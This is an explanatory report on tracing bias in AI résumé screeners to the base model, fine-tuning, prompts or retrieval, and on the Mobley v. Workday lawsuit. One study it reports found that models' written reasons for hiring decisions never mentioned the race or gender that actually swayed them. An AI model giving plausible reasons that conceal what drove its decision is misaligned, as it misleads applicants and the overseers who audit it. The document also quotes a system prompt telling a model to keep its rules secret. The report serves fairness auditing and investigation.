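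Shapley values have an advantage over a but-for test when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the fine-tuning and the prompt would each produce a 2-point gap alone, and the gap is still 2 points with both. Removing either one would leave the gap unchanged, so a but-for test would attribute none of it to either, while Shapley values would attribute 1 point to each. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to legal cases of this kind. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* adds that dividing damages by Shapley values gives potential injurers the right incentives to take care, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

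A more practical weakness is that the shares depend on how the investigator divides the system. Suppose the investigator counts the search program and the documents as two components, and the interaction requires both and the prompt. The interaction's 1.5 points then split three ways, so the prompt's share falls from 1.25 points to 1.0 and retrieval's total rises from 0.75 to 1.0. A vendor could reduce its apparent share just by proposing a longer list of other parties' components. The parties can limit this by agreeing on the list before the tests begin, though they may not be able to agree on one.

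Shapley values also average over versions of the screener that nobody used. *Compositional RL* defends the average as a model's expected usefulness across all the teams it might join. That makes sense for a model that could join many teams, but the invented screener always ran with all three components. An employer deciding what to fix first needs to know the effect of removing or changing components in the full system. Changing the prompt would reduce the gap by 2.0 points, and emptying the library would reduce it by 1.5. Testing the unused versions is still useful because it reveals the interaction between components.

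*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests a more modest use of the numbers, which may have no meaning of their own but can still rank the causes. Even a ranking needs precise data. In the invented test, the prompt's share exceeds retrieval's by 0.5 points, but if the errors are independent, that difference has a standard error of 0.63, so retrieval's true share could easily be the larger one.

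## Telling the base model's bias from bias added by fine-tuning

In the tests of the invented screener, fine-tuning added half a point to the gap regardless of which other components were in place, but that figure doesn't show why. The recruiters' old decisions might have taught the model a new preference, or the extra training might have brought out an association that the base model already had. The vendor chose the examples but the provider trained the base model, so the two companies are likely to disagree about which explanation is right.

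Bias transfer occurs when a base model's bias passes into the system adapted from it. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes that a model absorbs in pre-training, its original training on a huge body of text, become harmful behaviour on specific tasks after adaptation. To test this, a researcher makes copies of a base model with more or less bias, fine-tunes them all on the same examples and then measures their bias. If the hypothesis is right, copies that start with less bias should end with less. The researcher then keeps the base model fixed and changes the fine-tuning examples.

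### Early tests pointed to the fine-tuning data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues ran both halves of this test on RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. One task was to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For the base model, bias meant associating "she" or "he" more strongly with an occupation. For the fine-tuned model, it meant correctly identifying that occupation more often when the biography had originally used one pronoun than when it had used the other. The second task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the model might wrongly flag harmless mentions of groups such as gay or Jewish people.

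The researchers altered the base model by applying a debiasing algorithm, adding random noise to its word representations, and replacing all its weights with random ones, which is equivalent to no pre-training. In the biographies task, none of these changes reduced bias much. However strongly they applied the debiasing, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even without pre-training, the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern. In the toxicity task, adding noise or removing pre-training modestly reduced the median bias, but not the largest biases.

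Before any of these changes, the base model's biases correlated with the fine-tuned model's, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for the terms describing groups. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the same stereotypes appearing in the text used for both stages of training. In their regression for the biographies task, when the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percentage points higher, the fine-tuned model's recognition rate for "she" biographies, relative to "he" biographies, was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the base model's bias corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

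The reverse experiment suggests that the bias doesn't come from the fine-tuning data alone. When the researchers rebalanced the pronouns within each occupation, the fine-tuned model's bias hardly changed. Deleting every comment that mentioned a group from the toxicity data also made little difference to the pre-trained model's bias, probably because the model had already learned from the web that words such as "gay" often appear in insults. But when they deleted those comments and also skipped pre-training, the remaining pattern of bias had no detectable correlation with the original.

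This resembles the earlier example in which two components could each produce the same gap alone. Pre-training and the fine-tuning data each seem to have been enough to produce much of the bias in the toxicity task, so removing only one left much of it in place. An investigator who altered only the base model would wrongly have concluded that it didn't contribute to the bias. But the comparison is imperfect because accuracy in this task fell from 94% to 67% without pre-training.

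*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated most of these tests on BERT, a similar model. The three work in model risk management at Wells Fargo, though the paper doesn't represent the bank's views. They too found that bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias in the base model, and that rebalancing the biographies didn't help. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she". This reduced the pre-trained model's bias in every occupation.

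Baksi and colleagues write in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect. Their results support the narrower claim that removing words that hint at gender can work where equalising the numbers of men and women doesn't. So the vendor of a résumé screener can't rule out its fine-tuning data as a source of bias just by showing that the data contained equal numbers from each group.

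### Bias does carry over when developers use prompts

Many vendors write instructions for a model and never fine-tune it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias carries over when it is only prompted. They used two versions of Llama 3, one Falcon model and one Mistral model, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she was kind", and the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. The researchers defined bias as the difference between how often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male and how often it did when the pronoun was female.

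They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation of the text and from its answers to a prompt, with or without worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age bias but as low as 0.42 for nationality bias.

A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but the amount of bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a prompt without examples, yet the correlation stayed high. An employer would consider it a big improvement if its outcome gap fell by more than half, so an investigator should report the size of the gap before and after adaptation as well as any correlation.

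The provider's own fine-tuning also left the pattern largely intact. Providers usually train a raw model on examples of instructions and good responses before releasing it as a chat model. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of two models and found a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon.

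### Why the results differ

The method of adaptation is probably the most important difference. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model's associations very likely remain. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can overwrite some of those associations, but it also introduces a second dataset with its own biases.

The type of model may also matter, but it doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. RoBERTa and BERT learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while chat models predict the next word from the text before it and are usually far larger. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cao and others that found no transfer after fine-tuning in either type.

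The choice of measure can also hide a relationship. Steed and colleagues compared the base model's word associations with the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after prompting. If a debiasing algorithm improves a model's score on a word-association test without removing the underlying bias, one wouldn't expect the fine-tuned model to improve. This is a reasonable objection to the debiasing result, but not to the result without pre-training, because that experiment removed everything the base model had learned.

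The studies also addressed different questions. Sivakumar and colleagues report a correlation but do not claim that it is causal, because they never altered the base model's bias. Steed and colleagues found a correlation too, but it mostly disappeared once they accounted for the fine-tuning data.

### More recent models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more direct test on larger models. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Results from versions of Llama 2 and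 Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported this finding.

The raw models often had little visible bias. One test measures whether a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of its logic, on a scale from −1 to 1. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pre-training creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning then brings out. If they are right, a provider can't rule out its base model as a source of bias just by showing that the model passes a bias test before fine-tuning.

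This is good evidence that pre-training can matter a lot even after fine-tuning, but applying it to hiring takes care. Errors in reasoning differ from gaps between groups, although the 32 biases include stereotyping. The fine-tuning data also consisted of general instructions, and thousands of recruiters' decisions that all favoured one group might have a much stronger effect.

Research on hiring hasn't closed this gap. The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues found that gender bias, like racial bias, depended on the model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither gender. Every model did the same task, so this is strong evidence that a vendor's choice of model matters. But the audit didn't test whether these differences change after a vendor fine-tunes the models.

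Fine-tuning can also reduce bias. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, trained a model to rewrite job descriptions so that a recommendation system would match them with a more diverse set of candidates, and tested it on a real hiring platform. For a résumé screener, the most useful experiment would be to fine-tune several current chat models on the same recruiters' decisions, then change the decisions and repeat. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that providers should investigate which biases persist through pre-training and fine-tuning, or disclose enough for outsiders to do so.

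### How a base model can limit the vendor's options

A base model can affect a fine-tuned model's fairness even if the fine-tuned model doesn't inherit its bias. In the bird-classification experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, the background of each picture, land or water, stood in for a protected trait. The researchers trained both the base and the fine-tuned models to minimise

prediction error + α × unfairness

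where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. They defined unfairness as a difference between the two backgrounds in the rate of positive classifications, in false positives, or in both false and true positives. The definition could differ between the two stages.

The more weight the base model's training put on fairness, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost in reaching a given level of fairness. Using the same definition of fairness in both base training and fine-tuning did not consistently help.

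Hopkins and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. The base model computes features φ₁(x), …, φₙ(x) from an input x and outputs their weighted sum, w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x). Fine-tuning keeps the features but replaces the weights w with new weights r, so the vendor can undo the provider's fairness constraint through its choice of r. But they prove that undoing more of the constraint requires larger weights, while the vendor's own fairness goal limits their size. The vendor may therefore have to compromise on that goal or on accuracy.

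A provider might correctly show that its base model selected equal shares of each group, while the vendor correctly replied that the same model had left it with a bad tradeoff between accuracy and the vendor's own standard of fairness. Measuring one outcome gap wouldn't resolve this dispute. The vendor would have to fine-tune an alternative base model at several values of α and show that it could have achieved a smaller gap with equal or better accuracy. It is unclear whether the effect is large in language models, especially when fine-tuning changes more than the last layer.

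### Whether unrelated employers reject the same people

An investigator who can't retrain a model may still find evidence of its influence by comparing the decisions of several deployers. If unrelated employers use the same base model with different fine-tuning, prompts and cutoffs, and they all reject the same people, there is good reason to suspect the shared model.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions were independent, about 250 people would receive two rejections. If 400 do, the ratio is 400 ÷ 250, or 1.6.

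The researchers expected systems that shared more components to have higher ratios. In tests on credit and census data, models trained on identical records did generally fail the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In tests on detecting earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, systems built on CLIP, a general image model, had lower ratios than systems trained from scratch.

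The method of adaptation also affected the ratio. With both CLIP and RoBERTa, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged base model led to a higher ratio than fine-tuning the whole model. But a lighter form of fine-tuning, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, led to about the same ratio as full fine-tuning. An investigator therefore can't use the proportion of unchanged parameters to estimate how much of a base model's behaviour remains.

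A further difficulty for discrimination cases is that systems can repeatedly fail the same people without those people belonging disproportionately to one group. In the census data, the ratios were clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for racial groups.

The later study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues found the pattern in real hiring. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so independent decisions at that rate would have rejected only about 3% of these people from all four. By contrast, when an earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, the callbacks were consistent with independent decisions.

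Even so, the shared vendor is only one possible reason, and these models scored games rather than text. The pymetrics system reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad performance could affect several applications even if the models were quite different. The applicants may also have been poorly suited to all the jobs, which the researchers couldn't check independently.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used the same model, they would choose the same people and exclude the other 75%. When 20 employers used a mixture of models, around 20% of applicants still got no interviews. If the decisions had been independent, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would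 have got none.

Using the same model therefore makes a large difference, but different models also reject many of the same people. Some of those people may have been a poor fit, so Kim and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with human ones. The errors of two models typically had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher when both models came from the same company, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so it may become harder to identify a provider from a pattern of rejections as models improve.

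*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) notes that models can fail on the same inputs because those inputs are difficult or because the models have features in common, such as similar gaps in their training data. It found that commercial systems sometimes all failed on images that human annotators agreed about, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain shared failures.

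An investigator can strengthen this evidence by adding a deployer that uses another provider's model. In the example with two employers, 150 more people received two rejections than expected by chance. Suppose a third employer with a different base model also rejects half of the applicants and shares 370 rejections with each of the other two. Then 120 of the 150 extra shared rejections could have arisen without a shared base model, and only about 30 are evidence of its effect. To connect those 30 to discrimination, the investigator could run matched pairs at all three employers. If changing the name lowers scores at the two that share a model but not at the third, the shared model is much more likely to be the source of the bias.

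### What an investigator can infer

If the vendor only prompts the model and hasn't fine-tuned it, the bias must come from the provider's model, the rest of the vendor's or employer's system, or an interaction between them. If the vendor has fine-tuned the model, the published experiments can help investigators decide what to test, but they can't show which source matters more in a particular screener. Investigators can't use RoBERTa's results to rule out bias from a current chat model, or results from prompted models to rule out bias from a vendor's training examples.

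An investigator who has the fine-tuning data can check whether recruiters favoured group A among people with similar résumés. The vendor can then retrain the original base model on the same résumés, with the recruiters' decisions adjusted to remove that preference. In the invented screener, the full system has a gap of 3.0 points, which falls to 2.5 if the original base model replaces the fine-tuned one. If the gap is also 2.5 with the retrained model, the recruiters' decisions are the likely source of the extra half point. If it is still 3.0, the source is probably something else, such as an association in the base model that training on any résumés would bring out.

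With a separate sample for each version, the investigator would need roughly 50,000 matched pairs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. As before, reusing the same pairs and repeating the runs would reduce that number, and the vendor should retrain the model more than once.

Without the fine-tuning data, the investigator can still compare the fine-tuned model with its base, if the provider can run both. That would show how much bias fine-tuning added, but not whether the recruiters' decisions caused it. If the employer kept the decisions it supplied, the investigator can check whether they favoured group A. If they did, they would be a plausible source of the bias, though the vendor might have removed them from the training data or outweighed them with examples from other customers.

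If the base model is also unavailable, the investigator has only the finished model. Matched pairs can still show that it gives lower scores to résumés with group B's names, and changing the prompt can show whether the instructions contribute. The investigator can then attribute the result to the fine-tuned model as a whole, but can't tell how much of it came from the provider's training and how much from the vendor's.

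## Bias that enters through prompts and retrieved documents

A vendor can change how a model treats applicants by changing the text around each résumé, without altering the model's weights. A model's existing associations tend to survive prompting, but the prompt can affect how much they influence a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that ordinary details about an employer in the prompt could produce racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview recommendations.

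### Ordinary company details produced a gap

The researchers took 120 real résumés for IT jobs, dropped nine very long ones from most tests, and added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They asked the models whether to interview each candidate. The commercial models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet, and the open-weight ones were Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. All these models are now more than a year old.

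Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Another forbade discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. A third told the model to look for hidden assumptions and check that any missing requirement was necessary. The longest, at three paragraphs, argued that favouring applicants of any race replaces one bias with another.

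These instructions seemed to work when the prompt was simple. The researchers then added an employer's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The table gives the average gap across the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means the gap was in favour of Black applicants.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | General Motors details and "top 10%" rule |
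|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The gap reached 14.9 points with a single instruction. The commercial models' gaps averaged about 7 to 9 points with the Meta details. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

Asking the commercial models to write brief reasoning before answering reduced the racial gap to 4 points or less. The "top 10%" rule then brought it back to 5–8 points. Part of the initial drop for Claude may be due to a change of model, because the researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet for the direct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoned ones.

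Some of the increase in the gap could reflect stricter selection. With the simple prompt, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few decisions for a name to change. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé evaluation, warns that a system can look unbiased because it is bad at distinguishing between candidates. The Meta details cut Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%. But if its scores followed a bell curve and a name added the same small amount to a candidate's score with both prompts, the gap would have grown from 1.9 points to only about 3.5. It grew by more than that, so the details must also have made the name matter more.

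Meta's description included a passage about wanting "as many different voices" as possible, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority applicants. But when the researchers deleted the diversity-related text, gaps of similar size remained in the commercial models. They also found gaps when they used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas. An investigator therefore can't rule out a prompt as a source of bias just by reading it.

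Other models and résumés can produce the opposite bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models favoured résumés with languages, hobbies and volunteering associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for explanations may have increased the bias.

### Written reasons did not reveal the bias

For the tests with significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and again found no mention of either trait.

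In one example, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her IT skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable in an employer's files, so the problem is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

### Editing the signal inside the model

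As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that text about men tends to lie further one way and text about women further the other. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove the signals of race and gender:

1. They ran a separate set of invented decision scenarios through the model, in versions that suggested a Black or a white person, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
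2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the whole list to length 1. This gave a direction, u.
3. They calculated how far along u each group's average lay, and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves it to the midpoint along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. They did the same for gender.

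For example, suppose the white average is at 4 along the direction and the Black average is at 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit would move activations at 4.5 and 1.8 to 3.

The edit reduced the average racial gap with the Meta details to 0.6 points or less in all four open-weight models. Across all the tests, the average gaps stayed below 2.5 points. These averages somewhat understate the bias, because opposite gaps under different instructions can cancel out. The largest remaining gap under a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women.

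The researchers also tested the edit with college affiliation as the signal. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured the Black colleges' alumni by up to 7.6 points on average, and the edit removed most of this gap. This suggests that much of the effect came from the models' internal representation of race, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

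This is good evidence that the name affects the decision through a representation inside the provider's model. It doesn't establish why the model responds to this signal more strongly in some contexts than in others.

The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate to 67%, from about 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain a rate well above both groups' original rates. An investigator should therefore repeat the test with a random direction and an edit of similar size. If that also closes the gap, the original result is only weak evidence about the role of race.

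The edit could help diagnose the invented screener's 3.0-point gap. If the gap nearly disappeared when the vendor reran the 2,000 pairs with the edit on, that would suggest the gap depends on the model's representation of group membership. If most of the gap remained, the investigator should look for differences that arise before the text reaches the model, such as a parser that garbles some names. The test requires access to the model's weights, so only the provider can run it on a closed model.

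### Each side's best argument

The gap in these experiments is hard to attribute to either the provider or the deployer because the deployer supplied the context, the provider trained the model's response to it, and neither alone produced most of the gap.

The provider can argue that its model was close to neutral until the deployer changed the prompt. The provider can't test every company description in advance, but each deployer has only its own prompts to test, and a matched-pair test doesn't require access to the model's weights. The deployer also chose the stricter selection rule and whether to ask for reasoning, and both choices affected the gap.

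The deployer can reply that it wrote nothing about race, told the model not to discriminate, and added the kind of information that any employer would include. The gap appeared with several companies' descriptions and remained after the diversity language was removed. A provider that sells a model for hiring should expect such prompts and test the model on them. If the model is closed, only the provider can inspect or edit the representation responsible for the gap.

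The results partly support both arguments. With the same Meta text, the average gap ranged from 2.1 to 11.6 points depending on the model, so the choice of model mattered a lot. But the prompt mattered too. Gemma-2 27B had the smallest gap with the Meta details, but with the General Motors details and the "top 10%" rule, its gap was more than twice as large as Gemma-3 27B's. A provider therefore can't certify its model, or a deployer its prompt, as neutral in every combination of the two. The deployer or its vendor was best placed to detect the gap, and the provider to correct the model's response.

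### Prompts written in layers

The deployer may have written only one layer of the prompt, which can also include the vendor's instructions and the provider's general rules. Standing instructions usually go in a system prompt, which takes priority over the user's messages. According to Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, each party can usually see only the text it wrote. They cite a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to its customers, which tells the model to keep its rules secret because they are "confidential and permanent".

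The researchers tested whether a model's answers depend on where demographic information appears in a prompt. They told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, defined by traits such as religion, disability or political view, and put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. They then asked for 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups and used a classifier to score how negative each description was. For each group described, they measured the difference between the most and least negative descriptions across users.

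Placing the information in the system prompt increased this difference in five of the six models. The largest increase was 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, that model wrote that centrists maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation. When the user's message gave the same identity, it described centrists in neutral terms.

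However, the comparison changed the wording as well as the position. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only gave the identity. That instruction could explain much of the difference. A cleaner test would use the same wording in both positions.

Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and financial services. In five of the six models, demographic information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those produced without any. This information described the person asking, not the people being ranked, so the result doesn't measure a gap between applicants. It is most relevant to a hiring tool that adds the recruiter's profile to the prompt.

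Neumann and colleagues argue that an organisation that sees bias can't tell whether it comes from its own prompt, an earlier one or an interaction between them. That is true if it only looks at outputs, but it can learn more by changing the parts it controls. In the invented screener, the vendor could run a factorial test on its own instructions and the employer's text. If a gap remained with both neutralised and the library empty, the source could be the provider's hidden rules, the model's weights or the parser. Only the provider could test the effect of removing its hidden rules.

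### Separating the documents, the search and the model's response

Retrieved passages can affect a decision much as a company description can. In the invented screener, retrieval widened the gap only when the prompt included an instruction to prefer people like the current staff. An investigator can learn more by changing the documents, the search program or the model's response to the passages while keeping the other two fixed.

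Swapping the document collection tests whether the retrieved documents introduce bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* did this with 16 models, using questions that lacked enough information for an answer. In one, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones.

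Stereotypical documents raised the gender score in every model. The score for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B rose from −0.45 without retrieval to 12.21, and the score for o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from 2.12 to 9.67. With documents containing the opposite stereotypes, the scores were 0.79 and 4.81. The effect was much smaller when the question contained the answer, so retrieved profiles may matter most when a résumé leaves something unclear.

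Each document in this study was a single sentence. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using such short texts, because documents in real libraries are longer and more varied. Its tests used detailed documents and covered more than 13 types of bias. It concludes that outside context can reduce bias, but that asking the model to reason can increase it.

An investigator can test the search ranking without running the model by putting both versions of each matched pair through the search program and comparing the passages it returns. If the passages are identical, the ranking isn't treating the two versions differently. If they differ, the investigator can run the model on both versions with the same passages and see how much the gap in outcomes shrinks.

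Which passages a search retrieves matters as well as how many are stereotypical, so counting the passages about each group isn't enough. The researchers in the 16-model study kept the documents fixed and swapped the search method. BM25, which matches keywords, retrieved the smallest share of stereotypical documents, 46%, but GPT-3.5 had its highest bias score with it, 17.41. Contriever, which compares meanings, retrieved 59%, and the score was only 9.77.

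For the invented screener, suppose the 3.0-point gap falls to 2.8 when both versions of a file receive the same passages, and to 1.6 when the library also contains equal numbers of profiles from each group. As before, the gap is 1.5 with an empty library. Taking the changes in that order, the search accounts for 0.2 points, the mix of profiles for 1.2, and the presence of any profiles for 0.1.

The 1.2 points also depend on how strongly the model responds to the profiles. To measure this, an investigator can choose the passages directly and vary which group appears at each position. With three positions and two groups, there are eight arrangements. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used this approach on four open-weight models and fitted the equation

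R = w₁E₁ + … + wₖEₖ + L

where R is the bias of the answers, E is the balance between groups at each position, w is the model's sensitivity to that position, and L is mainly the model's own bias. The equation predicted the results of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. Some positions had negative weights, meaning that a passage about one group pushed the answers towards the other. The equation assumes that the passages' effects simply add up, so an investigator should check its predictions before relying on it.

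Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, instead measure exposure (how many passages from a group the model receives), utility (how much a passage improves the answer when used alone), and attribution (whether the answer follows from the passage). They tested two models on writing Wikipedia articles and titles, with topics grouped by features such as popularity rather than protected traits.

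Retrieval improved average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups. When Gemma-2-9B wrote geography articles, BM25 retrieval increased the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served popularity groups from 8.3 to 20.8 points. The attribution measure would be hard to use in a résumé screener, because a score of 68 doesn't follow from a profile the way a sentence might. It would be easier to remove one passage at a time and measure how the score changes.

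Instructions against bias can also stop working when retrieval is on. In the 16-model study, a two-step prompt that first replaced social attributes with placeholders cut the bias score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 10.02 to 0.69 without retrieval. With stereotypical documents, the score fell only from 24.01 to 23.0. The prompt did work for GPT-3.5, cutting its score from 14.53 to zero. A vendor that tested its instruction without documents therefore can't assume it works with an employer's documents.

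Biases in different components can also cancel out. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked models for the names of public figures, such as a famous athlete, and scored the answers from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.57 alone and −0.64 with an ordinary search program. The researchers then trained versions of the search program to favour women to different degrees. The search program needed a score of 0.32, or roughly two passages about women for every one about a man, to bring the whole system to zero.

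This can mislead an investigator who compares a system before and after a change. Suppose a model's own bias is −0.3 and half of any bias in the search carries through to its answers. A search program with a bias of +0.6 would make the whole system neutral, because 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. If the vendor replaced that program with a neutral one, the system's bias would become −0.3. The investigator would correctly conclude that the replacement produced the gap, but the remaining bias would come entirely from the model.

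## Disputes over hiring tools

The tests in the previous sections depend on records and reruns, and a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer either. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, rejected job applicants have spent almost four years trying to prove that Workday's software discriminates. Workday sells the software to employers, who use it to advertise jobs, collect applications and sort applicants.

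### A suit against the vendor alone

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

Mobley had no data on how other applicants fared, so he relied on the pattern of his own rejections. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), the news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that some arrived within hours, which raised the question of whether anyone had read his application. His résumé also named Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs consider a possible signal of his race. A language model might well react to the college's name, but when Karvonen and Marks added Morehouse and Howard to anonymised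 résumés, the models they tested favoured those applicants.

A fast rejection is good evidence that the decision was automated, but it does little to show whose rule caused it. Employers can set Workday's software to reject anyone who gives the wrong answer to a screening question, such as whether they hold a required licence. Such a rejection could arrive at two in the morning even if no AI had scored the applicant.

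A run of 100 rejections like Mobley's is also hard to interpret. It is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish a cause. For 2024, the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's figures of more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that average chance, only about one in 2,600 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But popular jobs attract far more than 13 applicants per offer. With a 1% chance each time, 37% of people who applied 100 times would get no offers.

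### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July she dismissed his intentional discrimination claims and let his disparate impact claims proceed. Workday had objected that it was not the employer, but Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and the laws on age and disability have similar wording. Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated some of an employer's traditional functions, including rejecting applicants, to its software.

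Lin contrasted the software in Mobley's complaint with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the software only carries out the employer's rule. Mobley alleged that the software in his case took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin was deciding only whether his allegations, if true, would support a claim.

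*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) develops this distinction into a general test. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to their control, and both sides agree to this. Control is hard to establish because an employer can't inspect a vendor's scoring method, let alone direct it. Chang argues that the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule them.

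Under Chang's test, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much its tool influences the hiring decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their files, but not if it supplies a candidate database without scoring or filtering. For tools that only make recommendations, the answer depends on what recruiters do. If they are free to disagree but almost never do, Chang would treat the recommendation as a decision and the vendor as an agent.

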